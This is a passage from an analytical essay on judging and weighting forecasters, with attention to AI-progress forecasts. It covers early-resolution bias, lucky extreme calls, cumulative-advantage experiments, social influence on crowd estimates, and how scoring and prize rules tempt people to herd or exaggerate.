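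A forecaster can also top a ranking by luck when many answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system making forecasts in September 2024 about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election that November. A careful system would average over both possible results, while one that treated its guess about the election as certain would score very well if the guess was right. When many systems are ranked, the top one is likely to have guessed confidently and correctly, so its score overstates its skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, varying the dates of both the forecasts and the outcomes, so that one election cannot decide every test. For questions about AI, the equivalent would be a record that spans several generations of models.

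### Events that come early

Questions about rare events don't always favour forecasters who give low probabilities. Many have a long deadline but can resolve Yes on any day before it. For example, a Metaculus question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026. It could resolve Yes as soon as that happened, but No only after the deadline. A dataset of all the questions resolved so far would include the early Yeses but omit the questions still pending.

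*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that checking calibration before every deadline has passed can make even a perfect forecaster look biased. Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events, each with its own probability distribution over time and its own randomly chosen deadline. The forecaster knew every distribution exactly and gave the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then checked calibration at ten points in time, using only the outcomes known by then. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied, so the forecaster seemed to have underestimated their probability. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, calibration was almost perfect.

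The same thing happens in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Of these questions, 35 (1.7%) were scheduled to resolve after the data were collected, but were included because the events had happened early. Counting them raised the frequency of Yes at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. This is an average across all forecast probabilities, so the shift could differ for the lowest ones. Still, it is not much smaller than the two-point difference between the forecasters in the example above.

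Datasets for testing AI systems have the same flaw, sometimes to a greater degree. In one set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% had resolved early, and in another at least 10% had. One of the questions was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. A system can deduce that the answer is Yes from the fact that the question has already resolved, without any information about Sudan.

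The effect on a ranking can be much larger than 1.47 points if most questions have distant deadlines. Suppose 20 independent risks each have a 3% chance of happening in any year, and the organiser asks whether each will happen within ten years. The correct forecast for each is 26%. A forecaster who thinks the yearly risk is 1% says 10%, and an alarmist says 80%. The table compares this with asking about one year at a time and shows who leads after the first year.

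| First year | Twenty one-year questions | Twenty ten-year questions |
|---|---|---|
| No events (54% chance) | All resolve No, and the forecaster who is too low leads | None resolves, and nobody has a score |
| At least one event (46% chance) | The accurate forecaster leads the low one | Only Yeses resolve, and the alarmist leads |

On a ten-year question that resolves Yes in the first year, the alarmist gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the accurate forecaster 0.54. If the organiser waited for all the deadlines, the alarmist's expected score would be 0.48 and the accurate forecaster's 0.19. An organiser can therefore favour the complacent or the alarmist on the same risks, depending on how the questions are phrased.

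Lehmann's main remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already resolved. This removes the bias completely, and Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its public track record. But on a panel with many long-horizon questions, it leaves mostly the short ones, where a run of Noes favours low forecasts. Waiting for the deadlines avoids that problem but means years without scores. Lehmann's example is a set of earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. They cover thirty years, so nobody can score them fairly until 2038. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the survey had put the thirty-year chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Taken alone, that looks like a bad miss, but it may be one of the unlikely events that should sometimes happen even when forecasts are accurate.

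An evaluator who can't wait could assume that the risk is the same every year and convert the thirty-year probability into one for the years that have passed. That assumption may be reasonable for earthquakes but is a poor one for a technology that changes quickly. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters at the start for a probability for each period up to the deadline. The organiser can then score the first year when it ends, counting the events that did not happen as well as those that did. For a rare risk, though, a ten-year question becomes ten one-year questions with probabilities of around 3%, and it still takes hundreds of independent questions to tell 3% from 1%.

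Leaving early resolutions in the data can also hide an error. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) excluded them and compared two kinds of Metaculus question. When forecasters gave a 25% chance to events with a fixed date, such as elections, 23.2% of them happened. For events that could happen at any time before a deadline, the figure was only 17.1%. Forecasts of the second kind were too high, and including questions that resolved Yes early would have made them look more accurate than they were.

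### When a correct extreme forecast is a bad sign

Readers who defer informally have no rule about which questions to count in a forecaster's record, and they tend to look at that record after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines such as "He told us so" about economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis. Forecasters who fail to warn of a disaster can be judged harshly. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, and the country's Supreme Court did not acquit them until 2015.

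Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show the problem with judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the first forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61, so anyone who looked only at those cases would have chosen the forecaster whose forecasts were deliberately biased.

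Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Forecasters who use all the available information know that extreme outcomes are rare and seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single striking signal predict them often. When an extreme event occurs, most of the people who predicted it may therefore be those who overreact.

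An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the 2.3% of outcomes above 2 count as extreme. Each forecaster receives an advance signal, which is the outcome plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the signal, because on average the other half is noise. A cautious forecaster makes this correction, while an impulsive one reports the full signal and has twice the mean squared error.

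The impulsive forecaster correctly calls 64% of the extreme events and the cautious one only 6%. If the panel has equal numbers of each, about 91% of the people who called any given extreme event are impulsive. Their false alarms distinguish them from the cautious forecasters. They predict an extreme event 8% of the time, and less than a fifth of those predictions come true. The cautious forecasters hardly ever predict one, but they are right about 61% of the time when they do.

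Denrell and Fang report that two laboratory experiments and professional economists' forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* fit their model. The analyst who made the most correct extreme forecasts of interest rates and inflation, with six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, after a jeans manufacturer told him that it couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

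This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small, and the economists' data cover only the three years from mid-2002 to mid-2005. According to a sceptical review on the blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang counted an outcome or forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% away from the average prediction. By this measure, forecasters with more correct extreme calls tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The reviewer objects that the link is partly automatic, since someone who often strays far from the average will collect both hits and large misses. That is true, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's point, since readers see the hits and forget how many attempts they took. A more serious limitation is that three fairly calm years can't show who would forecast best when extreme outcomes are common.

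*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model by the organisational theorist James March in which competitors with different averages and variability compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the most variable one, whatever their average. An organiser who picks the single best predictor of a surprise from a panel of hundreds runs the same risk of favouring variability. Choosing a broader group of good scorers reduces that risk but does not remove it.

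### After a surprise in AI progress

Suppose AI advances much faster in some year than most forecasters expected, but a few predicted it. If the organiser gives those few all the weight, the aggregate forecast might improve, or it might replace the old error with a new one.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability of a jump in AI progress each year. The steady forecaster always says 10%, and the bold one always says 60%. The organiser starts out 90% confident that the steady forecaster has the probability right and 10% confident that the bold one does. The table shows what happens if jumps keep occurring.

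| Jumps so far, one each year | Belief in the bold forecaster | Best forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 58% |

After one surprise, the organiser should double the forecast from 15% to 30%. Giving all the weight to the bold forecaster would raise it to 60%. If the next year was then quiet, an organiser who had kept both forecasters would lower the probability that the bold one is right from 40% to 23%, and the forecast would fall to 21%. An organiser who had dropped the steady forecaster would still be publishing 60%. This would also be entrenchment, but in the opposite direction and caused by an early success rather than an early run of Noes.

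After three jumps in a row, however, the bold forecaster should have nearly all the weight. This seems to contradict Denrell, who says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. Denrell would be right in the bell-curve example, where about 99% of the people who called two separate extreme events would be impulsive, up from 91% for one, so a longer streak would be a worse sign. The results differ because the bell curve never moves, so extreme events stay rare, whereas the organiser in the yearly example allows for the possibility that jumps have become common.

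If the curve does move, the cautious forecasters will be pulling every signal back towards an out-of-date average. Suppose the true mean rises by two standard deviations and nobody adjusts. The cautious forecasters' mean squared error then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while that of the impulsive ones stays at 1. The impulsive forecasters become more accurate once the mean has risen by about 1.4 standard deviations, even though their judgment has not improved. They may be the right people to follow until the cautious ones adjust, but they will keep overreacting to every signal after that.

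Counting surprises can help distinguish a lucky streak from a change in the world. If extreme events that should happen 2.3% of the time keep happening more often than that, the old distribution is probably wrong, whoever predicted them. Random overreaction should produce errors in both directions, so if most outcomes on a broad set of questions exceed the median forecast year after year, the panel's forecasts are probably too low overall. The organiser can then raise the aggregate forecast without deciding that any one forecaster has special insight.

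Repeated surprises are weaker evidence if they have the same cause. Three benchmark records set by one new model are closer to one jump than to three. In the example above, that would leave the belief in the bold forecaster nearer to 40% than to 96%. Questions about AI milestones also often have the form that produces Lehmann's bias. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. It could resolve "yes" as soon as a system won a medal, but it could resolve "no" only at the end of 2025. A list of such questions that have already resolved will therefore contain too many early successes, which makes anyone who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are.

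*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing which forecasts to score without looking at how they turned out. In one of its comparisons, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* selects the cases in which both systems being compared predicted a record, whether or not the record was broken. An organiser could do the same for AI by collecting every milestone to which someone gave a high probability, and scoring each one when its deadline passes. Suppose a forecaster gave 80% to twenty milestones and six arrived on time. Those six might have surprised everyone else, but the forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

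## Experiments on whether early success feeds on itself

A lucky run can put a less accurate forecaster ahead, but a lead due only to luck tends to shrink as more questions resolve. An early error lasts longer if being ahead helps the forecaster succeed again. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this happens in science, where eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and that credit attracts funding and further credit. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that promises more to those who already have, and the general process is known as cumulative advantage.

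Careers alone are poor evidence that early success feeds on itself. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) point out in *The Matthew effect in science funding* that a scientist who keeps winning awards may be benefiting from the first award or may be more able. The same is true of a forecaster who stays at the top of a leaderboard. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which people received early success by chance. They can assign success at random, or find a contest in which the lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser were nearly tied.

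### Eight charts of the same songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experiment randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero. The study measured a song's quality by the choices of the people who saw no counts.

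The team ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second version, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column ranked by downloads. Both times, downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the ranked column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result could happen.

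In a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let a download chart build up and then inverted it for later visitors to two of the worlds. The top song, with 128 downloads, now appeared at the bottom with 9, the bottom song appeared at the top with 128, and the songs in between swapped places in the same way. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, as later visitors downloaded the promoted songs more and the demoted ones less. But the very best songs climbed back up, so the inverted chart as a whole did not last. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total.

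A reader who defers to the top name on a forecasting leaderboard is in much the same position as a visitor who first plays the song at the top of a ranked column. Both experiments suggest that such readers would give the leading forecasters more attention than their skill deserves, and that several forecasters of middling skill could swap places by luck.

### Whether a false lead grows or shrinks

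*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyses the same data and offers a more hopeful reading. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs that Salganik and Watts swapped, the swap favoured the song that independent listeners liked less. In all 20, the better song's share of later downloads was higher than its share just after the swap, so the false lead was shrinking when the experiment stopped. By the second half of the downloads, the best song had overtaken the worst in both worlds, though in one by only 75 to 74.

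For the 2006 experiments, van de Rijt compared each world's ranking with that of the independent listeners, first for the early downloads and then for the later ones. In the first version, the average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost exactly what independent choices would have produced. In the version with the ranked column, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, which left about a third of the original gap from independent choice, and in one world it fell. Van de Rijt judges the correction nearly complete in both versions, but that seems too generous for the ranked version, which looks more like a leaderboard.

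These correlations also measure only the order of the songs. Van de Rijt accepts that social influence can exaggerate a real difference in quality. This matters for forecasts too, because an organiser who correctly identifies the better of two forecasters can still give that person far too much weight.

Van de Rijt also states a condition for a false lead to lock in, meaning that it never corrects itself. The next person's probability of choosing the inferior option must be at least as high as that option's share of past choices. Say 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but 95 of the first 100 happened to choose it. If the next person gives equal weight to personal taste and A's popularity, the chance of choosing A is 55%, halfway between 15% and 95%. That is below A's current share of 95%, so its share tends to fall, which makes later people less likely to choose it.

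The table extends this example to people who give popularity more or less weight. It shows how many more choices it takes, on average, for the better option, B, to catch up.

| Weight on popularity | Chance that the next person chooses A | Further choices before B draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | About 130 |
| 50% | 55% | About 420 |
| 75% | 75% | About 2,600 |
| 90% | 87% | About 390,000 |

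The lead eventually corrects itself in every row, but in the last row the correction takes so long that hardly anyone would still be around. The condition for lock-in covers only whether influence corrects itself, not whether it does so in time for a decision.

To observe a full correction, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people recruited online to choose between two options on each of seven questions, on topics such as wallpaper, modern art and fictional election candidates. Between 31% and 41% of those who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular option. Other participants saw false counts showing that about 93% of earlier choices had gone to this option. The first hundred of them chose it roughly half the time, the next hundred somewhat less, and by the end the option preferred by people who saw no counts led on all seven questions.

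The result changed when popularity controlled which options people could see. In another version, van de Rijt linked each newcomer to two earlier participants at random and offered only the options those two had chosen. When A has 93% of past choices, 86% of newcomers are linked to two people who chose A, so they see only A. Only 13% can choose between A and B. Under this rule, A's share grows whenever more than half of the people who have a choice pick A. On two of the seven questions, about an election and about environmental ideas, 54% and 55% of those with a choice picked the inferior option, and it locked in. Among people who saw no counts, only 40% and 31% had preferred it.

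An organiser who invites only forecasters whom existing panel members recommend, or a reader who sees only the top of a leaderboard, faces something like this version. The organiser may be willing to listen to a dissenter but can't choose one who never appears on the list.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that a lucky start brings a lasting advantage that does not keep growing. In an earlier field experiment, van de Rijt and other colleagues gave donations to randomly chosen projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Projects that received four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as projects that received none, but the researchers found no difference in how many reached their funding goals. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) describes the effect of arbitrary successes in four such settings as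 a multiplier that stays mostly stable over time. If forecasting follows that pattern, a forecaster with an undeserved early lead would keep a steady relative advantage in attention for years.

### Losing narrowly and giving up

Research grants are closer to forecasting panels than songs are, because reviewers try to judge ability using past achievements. The main Dutch scheme for young researchers scores applicants and funds everyone above a cut-off. Bol and colleagues compared applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups' scores were so close that luck largely determined who won.

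Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the original grant. Mid-career grants went to 26% of the winners and 10% of the losers. Yet the winners' publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award itself, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

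Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often. Only 40% of them applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and Bol and colleagues found that this was not because losers had left academia or moved abroad. Since 10% of all losers and 26% of all winners won a grant, the success rates among those who applied were about 25% and 44%. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers, about 18% of them would have. The difference in applications therefore accounts for 5 to 8 points of the 16-point gap, assuming that the people who didn't apply would have done about as well as those who did.

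A much larger replication supports the claim that winners are more likely to apply again better than the claim that reviewers favour them. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners later won another grant, against 18% of losers. This gap is far smaller than in the Dutch study, and their analysis leaves about a 9% chance that the true difference is zero or negative. Using a statistical model of all applicants, not only the borderline ones, they estimate that an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning, and 29% after losing. They found no consistent sign that reviewers gave previous winners higher scores. However, they could follow people only within the same funder,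 so some losers who seemed to give up may have applied elsewhere.

These studies suggest that a forecaster who narrowly misses a place on a panel might stop forecasting even though no one excluded them, a risk that is easy to miss if one looks only at weights. Their record would then end at the unlucky result. Traag and colleagues found a weaker Matthew effect at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. This may be partly because the agency offers bridge grants to strong applicants who just missed out. A forecasting organiser could do something similar at little cost by telling people how close they came and continuing to score their forecasts on the same questions as the panel.

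An early win can also make people better at the work. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) reports that British winners later raised more money but overall did no better on other academic measures. Women who won, however, gained more citations and influence in their field than women who lost. Similarly, a forecaster whose lucky start brings paid practice and quick feedback may become more accurate than others. The organiser would then be right to rely on that person, even though someone else might have done as well with the same help.

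### When forecasters see one another's answers

Cumulative advantage depends on people reacting to earlier success. Experiments on estimation show how such reactions affect a group's accuracy when the questions have right answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. They earned money only for answers close to the truth, so they gained nothing by conforming or misleading others.

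When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's central estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident. A ministry that consulted such a group of twelve would see close agreement and confidence without a significant gain in accuracy.

Individual accuracy did improve on average, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use in their analysis. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates. The same holds for Brier scores. If no attack comes, the two forecasters who put the chance of a cyberattack at 1% and 20% have an average Brier score of 0.020. Their mean forecast of 10.5% scores 0.011, and the remaining 0.009 is the variance. If they had compared notes and settled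 on 10.5%, their average score would have improved to 0.011, but the aggregate would have stayed the same.

Sharing forecasts can therefore improve people's track records without improving the aggregate. It also removes evidence of who understood the risk better, because once both forecasters say 10.5%, they will get the same score whatever happens. Organisers can keep that evidence by recording private estimates before anyone sees the others', then scoring those. The protocol that SaferAI uses already collects private estimates first.

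Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can improve a group's estimates under some conditions. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of connections; a centralised network, where one person had far more connections than the rest; or a control group, where people revised their answers alone. In the decentralised networks, the average answer became more accurate after people saw their neighbours' estimates. People whose first answers were less accurate tended to revise more, which moved the average towards the answers of more accurate participants.

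This works like track-record weighting, except that no organiser assigns the weights. If an accurate forecaster moves 10% of the way towards a less accurate one each round, while the less accurate one moves 50% of the way towards the accurate one, they converge on a figure that gives the accurate forecaster's initial estimate five-sixths of the weight. This depends on the more accurate forecasters also being the more stubborn. That may hold for general knowledge, where people have some idea of how much they know. It is less certain for AI risk, where few forecasters have found out whether they were right.

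In the centralised networks, the result depended on the accuracy of the person in the middle, and *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) identifies centralisation as the key property governing the wisdom of crowds. For example, ten forecasters might each repeatedly average their own estimate with that of a well-known colleague, who in turn averages their own estimate with the mean of the other ten. When they all agree, the colleague's original estimate accounts for half of the result and each of the others for a twentieth. The effective number of sources is then 3.6 instead of 11, and with a hundred followers instead of ten it would still be just under 4.

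If the colleague began at 1% for the cyberattack and the others at 20%, the equally weighted average would fall from 18.3% to 10.5%, which is an improvement if the colleague was right. Equal weighting doesn't prevent one member's dominant reputation from swaying the panel once its members have read one another's forecasts.

The evidence on group estimation is mixed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) notes that earlier studies conflict and finds that the effect depends on the spread of people's first answers. In the Zurich experiment, for example, the students' typical answer for the number of murders was 174 (by the geometric mean) and the truth was 198, but a few huge guesses pushed the ordinary average up to 838. Students who were shown the group's average saw the ordinary one, which tended to pull low estimates up towards the truth,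 so even the slight gain in accuracy in that condition came from a misleading number.

### What changes when there is a right answer

Lorenz and colleagues object to the music experiments because nobody can say that a hit song is wrong. Its quality is measured only by whether people would have chosen it on their own. A forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome that doesn't depend on how many people believed it.

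Forecasting differs from the download experiment in a more basic way than having an answer key. Each download adds to the count that the next visitor sees, so popularity directly produces more popularity, but giving a forecaster more weight does not improve that person's next Brier score. The forecaster with a lead of 22,000 to 1 in the earlier example would have had the same scores with no weight at all. In a formula that weights independent forecasts, early scores therefore affect the weights for a long time, but there is no feedback of the kind Merton described. Where outcomes arrive quickly, an undeserved lead should shrink.

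Forecasters need to judge independently, because copying can stop scores from correcting early errors. In a 2007 experiment that van de Rijt reanalyses, twenty or forty players took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using, and were paid for guessing correctly. Each player had privately seen one ball from the urn and knew all the earlier guesses. In theory, after a few identical guesses, every sensible player should ignore the ball and copy the others, so an early mistake could repeat forever. But when about 90% of earlier players had guessed wrong, 77% of the next players did, and when 64% had, 57% did. The share of wrong guesses fell because players relied on their own ball more than the theory recommends. Weighting by track record also depends on forecasters using their own evidence. If they report a blend of their own view and the leader's, their scores will be close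 to the leader's and the weights will hardly move.

A single dissenter can help others resist group pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another. When everyone who spoke before them gave the same wrong answer, they repeated it 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they repeated the wrong one only 9% of the time. These percentages won't apply to forecasts about AI, which lack the obvious answers of Asch's task. Still, if an organiser drops the only dissenter from a discussion panel, the panel loses that person's forecast, and others who have doubts may keep them private.

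Many questions about AI take a long time to resolve, and in the meantime reputation may still decide who gets attention, invitations and money. An organiser might give each paid question to one of two equally good forecasters, with odds in proportion to how many each has already had. If both start with one question, there is a one in five chance that one of them will end up with more than 90% of the work. This process, which mathematicians call a Pólya urn, is exactly on van de Rijt's boundary for lock-in, because the chance of being chosen next equals the share of past choices. Nothing pulls the shares back towards equality, and the panel gradually loses what only the less-used forecaster knew. Assigning some questions at random moves the process off that boundary.

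The evidence from forecasters covers only some steps of this loop. Denrell and Fang's study of economists bears on whether early success reflects skill. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) adds a second experiment, in which participants made financial forecasts, and concludes from both experiments that influence can make individuals as well as groups more accurate under the right conditions. The second experiment tested forecasting, but not what happens when some people arrive with a reputation from earlier questions. The evidence that narrow losers stop competing comes from grant applicants, and the evidence that restricted exposure causes lock-in comes from people choosing between pictures, songs and ideas. The students in Zurich also had no reputation to protect, so their experiment can't show whether forecasters would misreport their views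 to protect theirs.

None of these experiments randomly gave some forecasters a better reputation and then measured the effect on an aggregate forecast. A forecasting platform could test this by choosing newcomers with nearly identical scores and showing a badge next to the names of a random half. It could run several separate copies of the same questions, as Salganik and colleagues did with songs. It could then measure how far other people moved their forecasts towards those of the badge holders, who was still forecasting a year later, and whether the aggregate became more or less accurate.

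A cheaper study could use existing records. In the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, some people narrowly missed promotion with almost the same scores as others who got it. If those just above the cutoff later received more invitations and kept forecasting for longer than those just below it, the title was probably the cause. To find out whether the promoted group had also become more accurate, the researchers would need to persuade the people who missed out to forecast again, on the same questions as those promoted.

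## How rewards for accuracy change what forecasters report

Dissent can disappear from an aggregate because the formula gives it little weight or because the dissenter never states it. In the cyberattack example, a dissenter with little weight still has a 20% forecast on record, so a reader who distrusts the weights can recalculate the aggregate. But if the dissenter reports 3% to avoid looking foolish, no set of weights can raise the aggregate above 3%. Reporting 3% would also hurt the dissenter's record if the attack came, because they would gain only 1.1 log units on the high scorer instead of the 3.0 they would have gained by reporting 20%.

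### When honesty pays

The Brier score rewards honest reporting if forecasters care about the score itself. Someone who believes an event has probability p but reports y expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (y − p)². The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second term, (y − p)², is a penalty for misreporting that is zero only when y = p. An organiser who pays each forecaster according to their own score therefore gets honest reports from anyone who wants to earn as much as possible on average, whatever the others do. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this holds even if the organiser will probably never check a forecast, because a fixed chance of a check scales every expected payoff by the same factor.

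Few organisers pay this way. Most run competitions that reward only the top ranks, partly because one large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer. Witkowski et al. show how this changes incentives, using an example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reported 95% instead, they would win if the event happened, which they think has an 80% chance. Their expected Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.18, but only their rank affects the prize.

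The same incentive can push forecasts of rare events towards zero. If a forecaster believes the chance of an attack is 3% and their only rival reports 1%, reporting 3% gives the forecaster a 3% chance of winning, while reporting 0.5% gives a 97% chance. Having more rivals can reverse this incentive. If 99 rivals all report 0% and a lottery settles ties, also reporting 0% gives the forecaster a 1% chance of the prize, while any higher report, whether 3% or 50%, gives a 3% chance.

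Forecasters who want weight in future forecasts also have reasons to misreport, even when the organiser calculates the weights from a proper score. Suppose the organiser uses the Bayesian rule described earlier, and the dissenter, whose own estimate is 20%, expects the high scorer to report 1%. The table shows the dissenter's best report for several goals and the resulting weighted mean.

| What the dissenter wants | Dissenter's current weight | Best report | Aggregate |
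|---|---|---|---|
| The best expected score | Half | 20% | 10.5% |
| The largest expected share of the weight after this question | Half | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| The largest expected share of the weight after this question | A tenth | 39% | 4.8% |
| To beat the high scorer on this question | Half | Below 1% | Below 1% |

With half the weight, the dissenter has a lot to lose in the likely case that no attack comes, so it does better by moving its forecast towards the high scorer's. That takes the aggregate below the ministry's 5% threshold. With a tenth of the weight, the dissenter has less to lose and gains by exaggerating. The incentive to misreport is modest, however. When the two start with equal weight, misreporting raises the dissenter's expected share from 54.8% to 56.3%, and a mild preference for honesty would outweigh that gain.

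Forecasters can also protect their records by skipping questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know the probability exactly. For an average of 0.09, that range is 10% to 90%. A dissenter with that average who believes 20% would skip the cyberattack question, because their expected score of 0.16 would worsen their average, while the high scorer, who expects about 0.01, would answer it. Comparing people only with others who answered the same question, as Metaculus does, mostly removes this problem, since the dissenter would expect to score better than anyone who said 1%.

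### Herding and exaggeration

Many professional forecasters work without a published scoring rule. Their clients and employers judge who is well informed by comparing the forecasts with what happened. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) compares this situation with a winner-take-all contest and finds that the two create opposite incentives.

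Suppose an economist's private evidence points to 4% growth when the consensus is 2%. If the evidence and the consensus are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who expect honesty will see 3% and infer that the evidence pointed to 4%. But the economist expects 3% growth, and will look best informed if clients think the evidence pointed to 3%. The economist is therefore tempted to report 2.5%, the honest forecast for someone with that evidence. Clients may realize this and stop taking the forecast literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts then become vague and no longer lean towards the consensus, much as if the economist could credibly say only that growth will be above 2%.

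In a winner-take-all contest, the closest forecast wins the prize, and many rivals will be near the consensus. A forecast somewhat above 3% is a little less likely to be close to the outcome, but fewer people will share the prize if it is, so the economist exaggerates.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found a similar effect for probabilities in 2007. In their model, two forecasters care partly about a proper score and partly about beating each other, and competition makes their reports more extreme. According to LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest decision-makers correct for this by moving stated probabilities towards 50%. That would help if a contestant believed 3% and said 0.5%. But if a dissenter believed 20% and said 39% to regain weight, it would move the estimate even further from 20%.

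Studies of professional forecasters have found both herding and exaggeration. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Owen Lamont, 2002) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established.

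Staying close to the consensus is weak evidence of herding, because an honest newcomer with little private information would also forecast something near it. In *Who Herds?*, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006) avoid this problem by comparing forecasts with actual earnings. If an honest analyst forecasts earnings above the consensus, actual earnings should fall above or below the forecast about equally often. If the analyst is herding, actual earnings should usually be higher than the forecast. The study found that analysts instead tended to overshoot, exaggerating their differences from the consensus.

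Forecasting contests offer more direct evidence of gaming. The winner of a 2017 college basketball contest run by Kaggle, a data-science platform, told the company that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski et al. observe that predicting rivals takes effort away from predicting the event.

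Exaggeration doesn't always harm the aggregate. A plain average gives too much weight to information that all the forecasters share and too little to what only one of them knows. Competitive forecasters give more weight to their private information, which partly corrects this. Witkowski et al. cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which the average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. They reply that other ways of combining forecasts outperform the plain average in practice and can make use of honest reports.

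### Contests that reward honesty

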